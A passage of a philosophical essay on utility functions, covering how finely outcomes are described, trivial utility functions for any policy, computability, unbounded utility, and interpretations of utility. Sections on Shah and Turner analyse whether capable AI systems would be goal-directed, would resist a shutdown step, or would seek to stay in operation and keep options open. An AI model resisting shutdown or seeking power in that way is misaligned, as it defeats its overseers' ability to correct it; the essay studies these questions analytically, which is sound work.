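Baccelli and Mongin object that this description is incomplete. Someone who picks A and draws one of the first ten balls also has a reason for regret, because she could have had 500 million. If regret reduces the utility of her 100 million from 0.9 to 0.8 in those cases, A is worth only 0.89, and she should choose B. The refinement seemed to explain Allais's choices because it counted regret only where the explanation required it. When Baccelli and Mongin develop the idea using existing theories of regret and disappointment, they find that one can keep the axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both.

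### Changing the rule instead

One could also leave the outcomes coarse. Bossert and Suzumura give the guest an ordinary preference for an apple over no apple, and add a norm, which is a list of the options she may not take from particular menus. Her norm forbids taking the apple when it is the only one in the basket, and she picks the best option the norm permits. Her utility function keeps its simple domain, with 1 for an apple and 0 for none, and the norm separately represents her good manners.

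This describes her well, but it also leaves us free to fit any behaviour. Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restrictions on what a norm can forbid, so that their method can accommodate any norm. We could therefore attribute to an agent a norm that forbids everything except what she actually takes.

Schwarz would rather keep the simple expected-utility rule and put constraints on the utility function. He allows that for some purposes it may be more convenient to define "utility" only over material goods and revise the rule. When two people disagree about whether the guest has a utility function, they may just be using different conventions about whether to account for her manners in the utility function or in the rule.

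### A function for any behaviour

Now take refinement as far as it will go. Let an outcome be a whole history, a complete record of everything an agent observes and does. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does next after any history so far. For any policy $\pi$, define

$$u_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one that } \pi \text{ specifies} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

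An agent who follows $\pi$ is certain to get 1, and no history is worth more than 1, so the agent maximises the expected value of $u_\pi$. This holds for any policy, and the function is well-defined.

Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) gives a slightly different version, in which the agent gets 1 for each step at which it follows the policy. That works if the number of steps is fixed or unlimited, but it can fail if the agent can end its own history. Suppose the policy is to switch off at the third step. An agent that complies gets 3. An agent that refuses gets 2 for the first two steps and nothing for the third, but if it then follows the policy for four more steps, it ends up with 6. Scoring the history as a whole avoids this problem.

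The function $u_\pi$ fits everything the agent does, but a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense has to fit the agent's whole ranking of lotteries, including lotteries it never faces. One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. According to $u_\pi$, the robot ranks lotteries by the chance that it never misses a twitch, so it is indifferent between any two histories in which it misses a twitch, even if humanity flourishes in one and dies out in the other. The robot's twitching doesn't support this, because a function that gave those two histories utilities of 0.9 and −50 would fit the twitching equally well.

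The polite guest's refined outcomes have a milder form of the same problem. If the outcomes include the menu, we can add 10 to the utility of every option at the two-apple basket without changing what she picks from either basket. The addition would matter only for other choices, such as which table to sit at.

So the construction does not make the theorem trivial. An agent may rank lotteries over histories in a way that breaks independence, and then no function on histories represents that ranking, however finely we describe the histories. Shah also accepts this, noting that his construction uses an agent whose actions lead to known histories, so the axioms about lotteries do not apply. Only transitivity remains, and we can satisfy it by ranking the history the agent chose above those it didn't.

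However, we usually see an agent's choices and not its whole ranking of histories. We could define the ranking by how the agent would choose between two histories if it had plenty of time to think, but Shah replies that one could apply this definition to a thermostat or a rock. If we say that a rock can't choose, we need an account of choosing that covers AI systems but not rocks.

### What the attribution predicts

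Suppose we know only that a robot maximises some utility function on histories, and we have watched it for a week. Countless policies fit what we saw but differ in what the robot does tomorrow. Each policy $\pi$ maximises its own utility function $u_\pi$, so the robot maximises a utility function whatever it does tomorrow. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about any single record of behaviour, since the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others.

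Shah uses this against the common argument that a very capable AI system will look to us like an expected-utility maximiser, and that such maximisers are dangerous because they pursue goals that may differ from ours. Shah replies that "maximiser" changes meaning halfway through the argument. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his reply from the premises that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function doesn't make an agent goal-directed. The comment accepts this reasoning but claims that it misses an important connection between the axioms and goals.

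Shah relies on intuition for what "goal-directed" means. Grace (2021), who argues against him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The twitching robot doesn't seem to do this. Nor does an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A", or one that follows a huge table of randomly generated actions.

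Shah argues that these agents could still be intelligent. The robot could contain an excellent model of the world, including how to bring about all sorts of results, without that model affecting its movements. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot. But then our reason for expecting machines to have goals comes from facts about the people who build them, not from the existence of a utility function.

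The same distinction affects the worry that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. If we assign 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and mistakenly assign 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe, the function is slightly wrong but the only harm is a stubbed toe. The worry is reasonable for functions that are wrong about a broad concept, such as what people care about, but those are a small and special part of all the functions on histories.

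Alex Turner, who also works on the risks of AI, reached a more precise version of this conclusion. He asked whether similar means, such as staying in operation or keeping one's options open, are best under most utility functions. He compares a utility function with all the others obtained by shuffling its values among the outcomes. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, each of these functions corresponds to a preference relation that meets the conditions, so whatever is best under most of the functions is also best under most of the relations. The answer to Turner's question depends on what the outcomes are.

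For example, suppose a robot first enters either a closet or a hall, and then presses one of three buttons. In the hall, each button opens the way to a different garden. In the closet, the buttons do nothing. If utilities apply to the place where the robot ends up, there are four outcomes: the closet and three gardens. Four different values can be assigned to these outcomes in 24 orders, and a garden ranks highest in 18 of them. So under three quarters of these utility functions, the robot does best by entering the hall, where it has more options.

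If the outcomes are instead histories that include which button the robot pressed, there are three through the closet and three through the hall, because pressing a dead button still makes a different history. A history through the hall ranks first in exactly half of the possible orders, so knowing that the robot has a utility function on histories gives us no reason to expect it in the hall. Turner concludes that we learn nothing about what an agent will do from the fact that it meets the axioms over histories of actions and observations, but that in some settings meeting them over states is evidence that it will keep its options open.

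The strength of the evidence depends on the assumption that all shufflings are about equally likely. For example, a designer who wanted a robot to stay in the closet could easily give the closet the highest value.

### Which distinctions are allowed?

Decision theorists saw this danger long before these arguments about AI. Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that once Allais's prizes are redescribed, "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that without constraints on how we interpret outcomes, the theory is empty, both as a description of people and as advice to them.

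Around 1990 the philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as distinct if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The guest meets this condition, since good manners are a reason to prefer leaving the last apple. The voter who favours the top of the ballot does not, because the position of a name gives no reason to prefer one result to another. We therefore have to treat "Jones wins from the top of the list" and "Jones wins from the bottom" as one outcome, and if the voter strictly prefers whoever is listed first, she has no utility function on the outcomes that remain.

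The rule's effect depends heavily on what "rational" means. Baccelli and Mongin distinguish a thin sense, in which an agent's preferences only need to fit together given whatever she wants, from a thick sense, in which her wants also need a justification. In the thin sense, the rule excludes hardly anything. A robot that wants to twitch has a coherent reason to prefer histories with more twitching, so the rule still allows $u_\pi$. In the thick sense, the rule excludes $u_\pi$ for the robot, but we need a theory of what is worth wanting before we can decide whether an agent has a utility function, even though von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions were supposed to apply whatever the agent wants.

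James Dreier raised a different objection in 1996, that a preference can be rational without being the agent's own. Suppose the guest left the last apple because she didn't notice it was edible, and took one of the two because someone pointed them out. Manners would justify her behaviour, but they weren't her reason for it. If an outsider refines the outcomes to include politeness, the resulting utility function represents preferences she doesn't have.

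Under an alternative rule that Lara Buchak draws from Dreier's work, two outcomes are distinct if and only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. The two rules give different results for people who treat 400 dollars after a gain differently from 400 dollars after a loss. If Joyce is right that the difference shouldn't matter, Broome's rule merges the two outcomes, and no utility function explains both of these people's choices. If they mind losing 100 dollars more than they mind failing to win it, the alternative separates the outcomes, and such a function exists.

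Baccelli and Mongin prefer the rule about actual preferences and would use Broome's as a guide when asking the agent is impractical. I think they are right that the rule about actual preferences is better for *describing* an agent, because it makes the attribution a claim that could be false.

 

It is harder to apply, though. We can ask the guest whether taking the last apple is different for her from taking one of two. If we ask Allais's chooser whether the "nothing" on ball 11 is two different outcomes, the question may only puzzle her. Even if she mentions regret, this doesn't show that she divides up the outcomes as the theorist does. The twitching robot may not be able to answer such a question at all.

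### States instead of histories

Another reply is to define utility only on states of the world at a single moment. This excludes $u_\pi$ for most policies, because a state needn't show how the agent reached it.

Restricting utility to states rules out some preferences. Suppose a traveller pays 100 dollars to go from Amsterdam to Bangkok, another 100 to go on to Cardiff, and another 100 to return to Amsterdam, and each time strictly prefers the new state to the old one. If a state consists of her city and her money, her utility for being in Amsterdam must be higher after she has lost 300 dollars than it was before. If she also prefers having more money in any given city, no utility function on states can represent her preferences, though a function on histories can, since she may enjoy round trips.

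But that is also a reason to doubt the restriction, because people do enjoy round trips, and they want to earn their money honestly and keep their promises. A function on states can represent the polite guest's preferences, since a snapshot of the dinner table shows whether the basket is empty. It is harder to represent those of a guest who takes an apple only after everyone else has had a chance to take one, because the table may look the same whether she waited or not. Shah argues that functions on states can't capture everything we care about, and that we have no reason to assume an AI system would have one.

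We could include people's memories in the snapshot, so that it shows whether the guest waited. But then the traveller never returns to the same state either, because she comes back to Amsterdam older and with memories of Bangkok. If every detail counts, no state ever occurs twice, and a function on states is nearly as permissive as a function on histories. To keep the restriction useful we have to leave some details out, and we need a reason for leaving out the traveller's memories but not the guest's manners. (Some theories avoid complete states and assign utilities to events instead, but they still have to say which events an agent can distinguish.)

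### Shorter than the behaviour

The remaining reply is to allow any outcomes we like but require the function to be much shorter than a list of the behaviour it explains. In chess, "1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss" takes one line. We can use that line and the rules of the game to predict a great deal about how a strong player will move in positions nobody has seen before. A table of those moves would be far too long to write down.

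We have to consult the policy to calculate $u_\pi$, so using $u_\pi$ doesn't give us a shorter description of the agent's behaviour. Suppose a robot sees a red or a green light before each of 20 actions. Its policy needs an entry for every possible sequence of lights so far, which makes $2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{20} = 2{,}097{,}150$ entries. If the entries are random, $u_\pi$ needs all of them too. If the policy is "always twitch", $u_\pi$ is short, but the behaviour is already just as easy to describe without mentioning utility.

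This standard makes the attribution informative again. Suppose an agent makes 100 choices between two options, so it could behave in $2^{100}$ ways. There are fewer than $2^{51}$ descriptions of at most 50 binary digits. If each description specifies a function that settles all 100 choices, these functions fit fewer than one in 500 trillion of the possible behaviours. An agent is therefore unlikely to fit one of them by chance, and if it does fit one, we have some reason to expect the function to fit its next choice as well.

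The condition that the function settles the agent's choices is important because a function can be short and still predict nothing. If a function gives every outcome the same number, it is as short as possible, but every choice is a tie, so any behaviour is consistent with it.

With only two choices to go on, the polite guest doesn't pass, because her refined function has three values and we could write down what she did just as quickly. The function becomes worthwhile when we try it on baskets of three or ten apples, or on the last pear. If she takes an apple from every basket except those with one left, a single short function covers all of these cases. But if she takes apples from baskets of two, five and nine and not from the others, we would have to keep adding outcomes, and the function would grow as fast as the list of her choices.

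The length of a description depends partly on the language we use. We could give any function, however strange, a one-letter name and so describe it in one letter. The usual answer is to fix the language before looking at the behaviour. This works well when there is a lot of behaviour to describe, because the definition of a new word is then short by comparison. When there are only a few choices, whether a function's description counts as short can depend on the language we picked. We also have to count the length of everything else we need for the prediction, such as the agent's beliefs and the limits of its calculations. A weak chess player also wants to win, but to predict her blunders we would need to add a long description to the one-line function.

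Some agents are easier to describe without utilities. Someone who never lies follows a short rule, and a utility function that gives 0 to every history in which she lies only restates it. The function fits her, but it doesn't help anybody predict what she will do. Shah expects that a function a machine stores explicitly must be fairly simple, and that simple functions are particularly likely to produce goal-directed behaviour. But the connection between simplicity and goals is loose, since the truthful person's function is simple and she need not be trying to bring about any particular state of the world.

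## Must the function be computable and defined on every possible world?

Disputes about how finely to describe outcomes would end if every outcome were a complete possible world, because a complete description leaves nothing to add. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't require this, and the set of outcomes could be just three cities. But people who write about ideal agents often assume that utility is a function on complete worlds, and some add that a program must be able to compute it.

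Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, calls this view "reductive utility" and argues against it in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, which we could write as a list of answers to yes-or-no questions about particles or whatever else makes up matter. The utility function assigns each world a real number, and a program can calculate that number as accurately as we like.

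A list of particle positions contains no entry for "Cardiff" or "holiday", so if the traveller cares about beautiful cities, a utility function defined on such lists has to include a procedure for identifying cities and beauty from the positions. She also had preferences about holidays long before she heard of particles. If physicists replace particles with something else in their theories, the domain of her function changes, even if she wants the same holidays as before.

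### Utility on events

Demski prefers a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. In Jeffrey–Bolker theory, an agent's probabilities and utilities both apply to events, such as "it rains in Cardiff" or "I go to Cardiff". An event can be anything the agent can think of as true or false, so events about cities are as basic as events about particles. We can combine events with "and", "or" and "not" without assuming that they are built from complete worlds.

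The central rule concerns two incompatible events $A$ and $B$, at least one of which has a positive probability:

$$U(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,U(A) + P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}.$$

Suppose the traveller thinks there is a 15% chance that she goes to Cardiff and it rains, and a 5% chance that she goes and the sun shines. A rainy trip has utility 2 and a sunny one 10. Going to Cardiff then has utility

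$$\frac{0.15 \times 2 + 0.05 \times 10}{0.15 + 0.05} = \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 4.$$

We could also divide the trip by company instead of weather. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she goes alone, with utility 3, and a 10% chance that she goes with a friend, with utility 5. The rule gives $(0.3 + 0.5)/0.2 = 4$ again. If it had given 4.5, "I go to Cardiff" would have had two utilities. The traveller's probabilities and utilities must therefore give an event the same utility however we divide it. In the reductive view, we would calculate the utility of a trip to Cardiff from the utilities of all the worlds in which she goes. Under this rule, the utilities of the trip and of its rainy and sunny versions constrain each other, and none is more basic than the others.

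Utilities of events can be well-defined even if every event divides further. For example, suppose a spinner is equally likely to stop anywhere on a dial marked from 0 to 1, and the utility of "it stops between $a$ and $b$" is the midpoint, $(a+b)/2$. The first half of the dial gets 1/4, the second half gets 3/4, and the whole dial gets their average, 1/2, as the rule requires. Each of these intervals has exactly one utility, even though it can always be divided into smaller ones.

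We could treat the exact positions as worlds and give position $x$ the utility $x$. We could also give position 0.3 a utility of a million without changing the utility of any stretch of the dial, because the chance of stopping at exactly 0.3 is zero. So the utilities of the events don't determine a single function on worlds, and the agent doesn't need one to make decisions.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, agrees in her review of Demski's post that the choice of domain is a real problem. She thinks Jeffrey–Bolker theory offers only a hint of a solution, because it doesn't explain what language the events are expressed in or how an agent revises its utilities after an observation. She also doubts we need it. She intends her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, to handle changes in an agent's picture of the world while keeping a utility function, though she admits it has limitations.

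### Ranking only what seems possible

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) compares Jeffrey–Bolker theory with Leonard Savage's 1954 theory. Savage derived an agent's probabilities as well as her utilities from her preferences. He separated states of the world, which the agent doesn't control, from the consequences she cares about, and treated an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state.

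Savage's proof requires the agent to rank every such function, including absurd ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who likes lemonade more in hot weather, so one of the consequences has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". Some act must then have this consequence when the weather is cold. The more detail we put into the consequences, the more of these impossible acts there are.

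Herrmann and colleagues want a theory to include every proposition the agent can consider, including propositions about her own choices, and to leave out everything she regards as impossible. Savage's theory does neither; for instance, it gives the agent no probabilities for her own acts. Jeffrey–Bolker theory treats "I go to Cardiff" as an event like any other, and the agent ranks only events to which she gives a positive probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is again more demanding, since it requires the traveller to rank a 60% chance of Cardiff against a guaranteed trip to Bangkok even if she is sure that nobody will ever offer her a lottery.

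Some philosophers object to assigning probabilities to one's own acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi argued in 1991 that we can't make sense of such probabilities, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in 2002 that they are meaningful and often necessary for deliberation.

Events also have to be well-defined before their utilities can be. One commenter on the 2025 post describes an experiment in which a person wakes on seven days, each time with no memory of the earlier ones, and looks for money in one of two envelopes. Its location depends on her previous choice, so if she always picks envelope 1, she wins only on the first day. "The money is in envelope 1 today" is then true on one day and false on six, so it has no single truth value for the experiment as a whole. The commenter concludes that it isn't an event and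 has no probability. Herrmann and colleagues reply that we first have to give "today" a precise meaning and can then ask which probabilities make sense.

### Two sets of numbers for one ranking

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the lotteries come with known probabilities, and we use these to measure utilities. In Jeffrey–Bolker theory, we have to infer both probabilities and utilities from the agent's ranking of events, which often doesn't determine either.

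Suppose the traveller is certain to visit exactly one of the three cities. Here are two descriptions of her:

| Event | First probability | First utility | Second probability | Second utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.40 | −3 | 0.28 | −3 |
| Bangkok | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Cardiff | 0.30 | 4 | 0.42 | 2 |
| Amsterdam or Bangkok | 0.70 | −1.71 | 0.58 | −1.45 |
| Amsterdam or Cardiff | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
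| Bangkok or Cardiff | 0.60 | 2 | 0.72 | 1.17 |

Both descriptions follow the averaging rule and rank the six events in the same way. But she thinks Amsterdam is more likely than Cardiff in the first description and less likely in the second. The utilities also differ by more than the choice of zero and unit, because the step in utility from Amsterdam to Bangkok is smaller than the step from Bangkok to Cardiff in the first description and larger in the second.

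To get the second description, we multiply each probability by $1 + U/10$ and replace each utility $U$ with $0.7U/(1 + U/10)$. The same formulas work if we divide the cities into finer events, as long as every event has a utility above −10. An event with a utility of −10 or less would get a zero or negative probability. If the traveller's utilities are unbounded both above and below, every transformation of this kind gives some event a negative probability. Her probabilities are then unique, and her utilities are unique up to positive affine transformation.

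One of Bolker's conditions, called impartiality, shows which probabilities the ranking does fix. Suppose the traveller ranks two incompatible events equally, and we combine each with the same better event, which is incompatible with both. If she still ranks the two combined events equally, the original two must be equally probable. Otherwise, the better event would make up a larger share of the combination with the less probable one. This test works only for events that she ranks equally, so it can't compare Amsterdam with Cardiff. Jeffrey admitted that impartiality has little appeal of its own, and that "the axiom is there because we need it".

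The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests this lack of uniqueness may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored the theory, since they want to infer beliefs from preferences. Joyce thinks the theory is right not to guarantee uniqueness, because only excessively strong conditions on preferences would determine a person's beliefs. He points out that adding conditions on which events she considers more likely than others can give a unique result. Richard Bradley gets one by adding conditional propositions, such as "if it rains, I go to Cardiff", to what she ranks.

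### The button

Demski's objection to requiring computability uses a button that someone can press on any day. The world has utility 10 if she ever presses it and −10 if she never does. We can write each world as an endless string of digits, with a 0 for every day before the first press and a 1 for the day it happens. Every string has exactly one utility, so the function is well-defined, but no program can compute it.

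No program can calculate the utility of every string to within 1, because no finite number of days without a press rules out a later press. Given the string of endless zeros, such a program would have to stop after reading some number of digits, say 500, and print a number near −10. It would then print the same number for a world in which the first press comes on day 501, where the correct answer is 10.

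A computable function on endless strings must therefore be continuous, which means that digits far enough along the string make almost no difference to the function's value. If a press on day $t$ were worth $10/2^t$ and never pressing were worth 0, a program could stop after reading ten zeros and print 0, with an error of less than 0.005.

If utility applies to events, an agent can deal with the original button without inspecting an endless string. In Demski's example, she gives probability $1/2^{t+1}$ to a first press on day $t$, for $t = 1, 2, 3$ and so on, and 1/2 to never pressing. After $n$ days without a press, the probability that she will ever press it is $1/(1+2^n)$. Her expected utility is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day and −6 after two. These calculations are easy, and they imply that she should press the button at once.

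Kosoy replies that the example works only because the probabilities are simple. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random and presses the button on day $n$ if the program halts after $n$ steps. We can still compute the probability of any finite series of days. But the probability that someone *ever* presses the button is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can calculate to arbitrary accuracy. The event "someone presses the button" then has a well-defined utility that the agent can't compute either.

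Kosoy also questions whether we need uncomputable utility functions. Such functions can leave an agent with no best plan. If pressing on day $t$ were worth $10 - 1/t$ and never pressing were worth −10, it would always be better to press a day later. Demski's favoured version of his view uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved or refuted. He concedes that if waiting has some benefit, an agent using this method could put off pressing forever while coherently believing that it would eventually press.

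Another reply is to choose a simpler domain. The commenter zulupineapple says a utility function is "also reasonable" and proposes defining it on only two outcomes, "pressed at some time" and "never pressed". A program can then look up the utility of each outcome. But the agent observes one day at a time, so she still has to estimate which outcome she is in, and the difficulty is now in her probabilities instead of her utilities. Demski later said that he had set up a "false dichotomy". One can assign utility to events without wanting it to be uncomputable, and a function on worlds needn't be computable either.

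### A computable version of the theorem

With finitely many outcomes, the utility function is a finite list of numbers. Economists also use infinite sets of outcomes, such as all sums of money, and then we may not be able to calculate the function from the agent's preferences. The usual proof shows that the agent is indifferent between Bangkok and some $p$ ticket but doesn't give a procedure for finding $p$.

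Lopez-Wild's *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* gives conditions under which such a procedure exists. The set of outcomes must contain a list of simple outcomes that come as close as we like to all the others, as fractions do to the real numbers, and a program must be able to calculate the distance between any two simple outcomes. A simple lottery has finitely many simple outcomes, with fractions as probabilities. The main assumption is that for every simple lottery, a program can list the lotteries the agent strictly prefers to it and those she ranks strictly below it. When there are too many lotteries to list individually, the program lists regions that cover them. The agent's strict preferences must also stay the same under small enough changes to the lotteries, and she must satisfy independence and a version of the earlier continuity condition.

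Under these assumptions, there is a computable utility function whose expectation ranks all the lotteries as the agent does. We compute a utility by bounding it from above and below. If Bangkok's utility is 0.6, the lists will eventually include the traveller's preference for Bangkok over the 0.59 ticket and for the 0.61 ticket over Bangkok. By waiting longer, we can bring the bounds as close together as we like. But the lists contain only strict preferences, so we can never confirm from them that the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and the 0.6 ticket.

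Lopez-Wild also proves a partial converse. If the set of outcomes is computably compact, any computable utility function yields preferences that meet the conditions. Computably compact roughly means that whenever a sequence of regions covers the whole set, a program can find a finite number of them that also cover it. It is an open question whether the converse holds without this restriction. The theorem also doesn't limit running time, so a procedure that it guarantees could take far too long to use.

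The assumption about small changes excludes the agent with the button. Worlds where she first presses it on day 100, day 1,000 or day 10,000 get closer to the world where she never presses it, but their utility stays at 10 instead of approaching −10. She meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, and her utility function on worlds is well defined but not computable.

The same assumption limits how good an outcome can be. Suppose the agent's utilities have no upper limit, and consider lotteries that give an outcome of utility $2^n$ with probability $1/2^n$ and otherwise an outcome of utility 0. As $n$ grows, the lotteries get arbitrarily close to giving the outcome of utility 0 for certain, but their expected utility stays at 1. An arbitrarily small change can therefore reverse the agent's strict preference for an outcome of utility 1/2 over one of utility 0. So an agent who meets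 Lopez-Wild's conditions must have bounded utility, meaning that her utilities all lie between two fixed numbers.

### When the expectation has no value

A utility function can be well-defined on every outcome while the expected utility of a lottery is not. Toss a coin until it lands heads, and let the outcome have utility $2^n$ if the first heads comes on toss $n$. The probability of this is $1/2^n$, so the expected utility is

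$$\tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac14 \cdot 4 + \tfrac18 \cdot 8 + \dots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots$$

The sum grows without bound, which is a version of the St Petersburg paradox with utilities in place of money. If the outcome had utility $n$ instead of $2^n$, the expected utility would be exactly 2, so infinitely many outcomes and unbounded utility aren't enough to cause the problem.

The problem also affects other lotteries. A lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of the coin game, and Bangkok otherwise, also has infinite expected utility. An agent who thinks every option has some tiny chance of leading to the game can't use expected utility to choose between them.

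For other lotteries, the expectation depends on the order in which we add the terms. In the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, a player whose first heads comes on toss $n$ gets $2^n/n$ if $n$ is odd and $-2^n/n$ if $n$ is even. Weighting each outcome by its probability and adding in order of $n$ gives $1 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 - \tfrac14 + \dots$, which is about 0.69. If we take two positive terms for every negative one, the same terms add up to about 1.04. The lottery doesn't specify an order, so its expected utility isn't well-defined.

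Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't settle these cases, because it covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. The forum post *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* shows that applying the axioms to a larger set of lotteries doesn't settle them either. It constructs an agent who gives every outcome utility 0 but gives one infinite lottery utility 1. The agent still ranks all finite mixtures consistently, so no axiom fails. To exclude such an agent, we have to require her to rank infinite lotteries by their expected utility too. If we require this for all infinite lotteries, her utility must be bounded, since otherwise we could build a version of the coin game, and letting that game have an infinite value would violate continuity.

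*Unbounded Utility* (Goodsell 2023) describes two common ways to avoid the problem. Daniel Bernoulli, and later Savage, put a finite limit on the utility of any outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Jeffrey, allowed utilities to grow without limit but excluded any gamble whose possible payoffs have unlimited utility.

If we cap the coin game's utilities at 1,024, the first ten terms add up to 10 and the rest add 1, so the game is worth 11. But suppose the worst outcome has utility 0 and the traveller has a life worth 1,000. She would then refuse a 97% chance of *any* improvement if the other 3% meant the worst outcome, because $0.97 \times 1024$ is only about 993. Without a cap, she would give up that life for a one-in-a-million chance of an outcome worth $2^{30}$, since the gamble is worth about 1,074. Many people find both attitudes strange.

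Restricting the lotteries lets us keep unbounded utility, but the restriction is hard to justify if the agent can imagine both the coin and all the prizes. Jeffrey–Bolker theory turns it into a condition on her beliefs. Every event she considers possible must have a finite utility, so she must give very good outcomes probabilities small enough that the sum of probability times utility is finite. For example, she could give outcomes of utility $2^n$ a probability of $3/4^n$, but not $1/2^n$. Someone who believes she is about to play the coin game can't meet this condition unless she caps her utilities.

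Goodsell defends a third option: keeping both unbounded utility and the troublesome gambles, and slightly amending the classical axioms. He proves that the resulting theories are consistent, though they have surprising consequences. Utility is still a well-defined function on outcomes in these theories, but its expectation no longer ranks every lottery.

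## Does the existence of a function show that the agent has it?

Suppose none of the earlier difficulties arises, so the traveller ranks every lottery over Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, she meets all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and the function $u$ that gives the cities 0, 0.6 and 1 represents her preferences. Whether she has $u$ depends on what we mean by having it. James Dreier thinks the meaning of "utility" depends on what we want to use decision theory for. It can mean profit if we want to forecast what companies will do, but it needs another meaning if we want a theory of practical rationality, as Dreier does.

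### Three readings

On the *summary reading*, the usual one among economists, "the traveller has utility function $u$" means only that $u$ represents her preferences. In 2008, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict version, on which economic models should describe and predict choices without addressing their psychological causes. A committee can have a utility function in this sense if a function represents the preferences its votes express, even if no member's desires match that function.

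On the *causal reading*, the numbers describe something in the traveller, such as the strength of her desires, that causes her to choose as she does. This is Okasha's mentalistic view, the usual one among philosophers. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, use "utility" for the graded desires that appear in everyday and scientific explanations of behaviour. Some researchers go further and claim that particular areas of the brain literally compute utility. *The futile search for true utility* (2013) gives empirical and conceptual reasons to doubt that economists should base their analyses on such a quantity.

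On the *interpretive reading*, she has $u$ if it belongs to the best overall account of her as someone with beliefs and desires. The account has to make sense of what she says, notices and regrets as well as what she chooses. The philosopher David Lewis took this approach in 1974, when he imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how those facts would settle what Karl believes and wants. The interpreter has to assume that the agent is roughly rational. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of a book by José Luis Bermúdez, explains that this assumption connects mental states to behaviour, which we need because we can't observe mental states directly.

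Okasha thinks that the causal reading is better for describing how agents behave, but that we need the summary reading to tell them how to choose. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, defends the economists, arguing that even people who want to explain choices by everyday beliefs and desires should interpret the preferences in their models behaviourally.

People who use different readings can argue for a long time without disagreeing. In one online exchange, a commenter claimed that any agent that makes coherent, goal-driven decisions has a utility function, so an artificial general intelligence must have one. A sceptic replied that the theorem proves only that a suitable function exists, and that the machine might not know this function or be able to calculate it. The commenter answered that they had meant only that the machine's builders would have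 created a utility function without thinking about one. The sceptic also objected that if "coherent" just means meeting the theorem's conditions, the original claim is a tautology. That objection is a good one on any of the three readings, because a tautology can't show whether the machine will meet the conditions.

### From representation to reality

Meacham and Weisberg point out that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but this doesn't make it one. In their main example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences (which they treat as dispositions to act) stay the same. He now very much wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that he knows how, yet he still does what keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same utilities as before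 the blow, but they no longer describe what he wants.

According to Meacham and Weisberg, the objection that no mind could work like this relies on a law connecting desires with preferences, which is an extra assumption and not part of the theorem. The readings also differ on whether Holmes still has his old utility function. He does on the summary reading, because his preferences haven't changed, but not on the causal reading. On the interpretive reading, it depends on the rest of his life, such as whether he is dismayed to see Adler unharmed.

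The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* calls the missing assumption the Reality Condition: if we can represent someone as maximising expected utility, then she really does maximise it. The mathematics can't establish this, because we can calculate utilities from preferences and preferences from utilities, and neither calculation shows which depends on the other.

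Meacham and Weisberg ask whether such an assumption is a factual claim or a definition, and they reject it either way. As a claim about actual people, it conflicts with a lot of evidence. Many people will drive across town to pay 40 dollars for groceries instead of 50, but not to pay 2,285 dollars for a computer instead of 2,295. If we explain this by supposing that they get great satisfaction from a large percentage off, and adjust utility in the same way for every other habit and impulse, utility becomes whatever is left of a preference after we subtract the effect of beliefs, and it is no longer interesting that people maximise it.

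A more cautious claim is that *if* someone met the conditions, her desires would match $u$. Meacham and Weisberg compare this to claiming that a perfect utilitarian would have no bodily desires. We have never met one, and a person might become one through an iron will, or by befriending every creature that can feel, while keeping all her bodily desires. Similarly, an agent could come to meet the theorem's conditions in many ways, and her desires would match $u$ in only some of them. This argument is weaker for machines, since an engineer can build one that meets the conditions and then inspect its workings, but the evidence then comes from the inspection rather than from the theorem.

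We could instead define utility as whatever the theorem assigns. Cozic and Hill assess the general idea that such theorems define the terms of decision theory in *Representation theorems and the semantics of decision-theoretic concepts* (2015). Meacham and Weisberg object that defining utility this way makes the advice "maximise expected utility" empty, because only agents who already follow it would have utilities.

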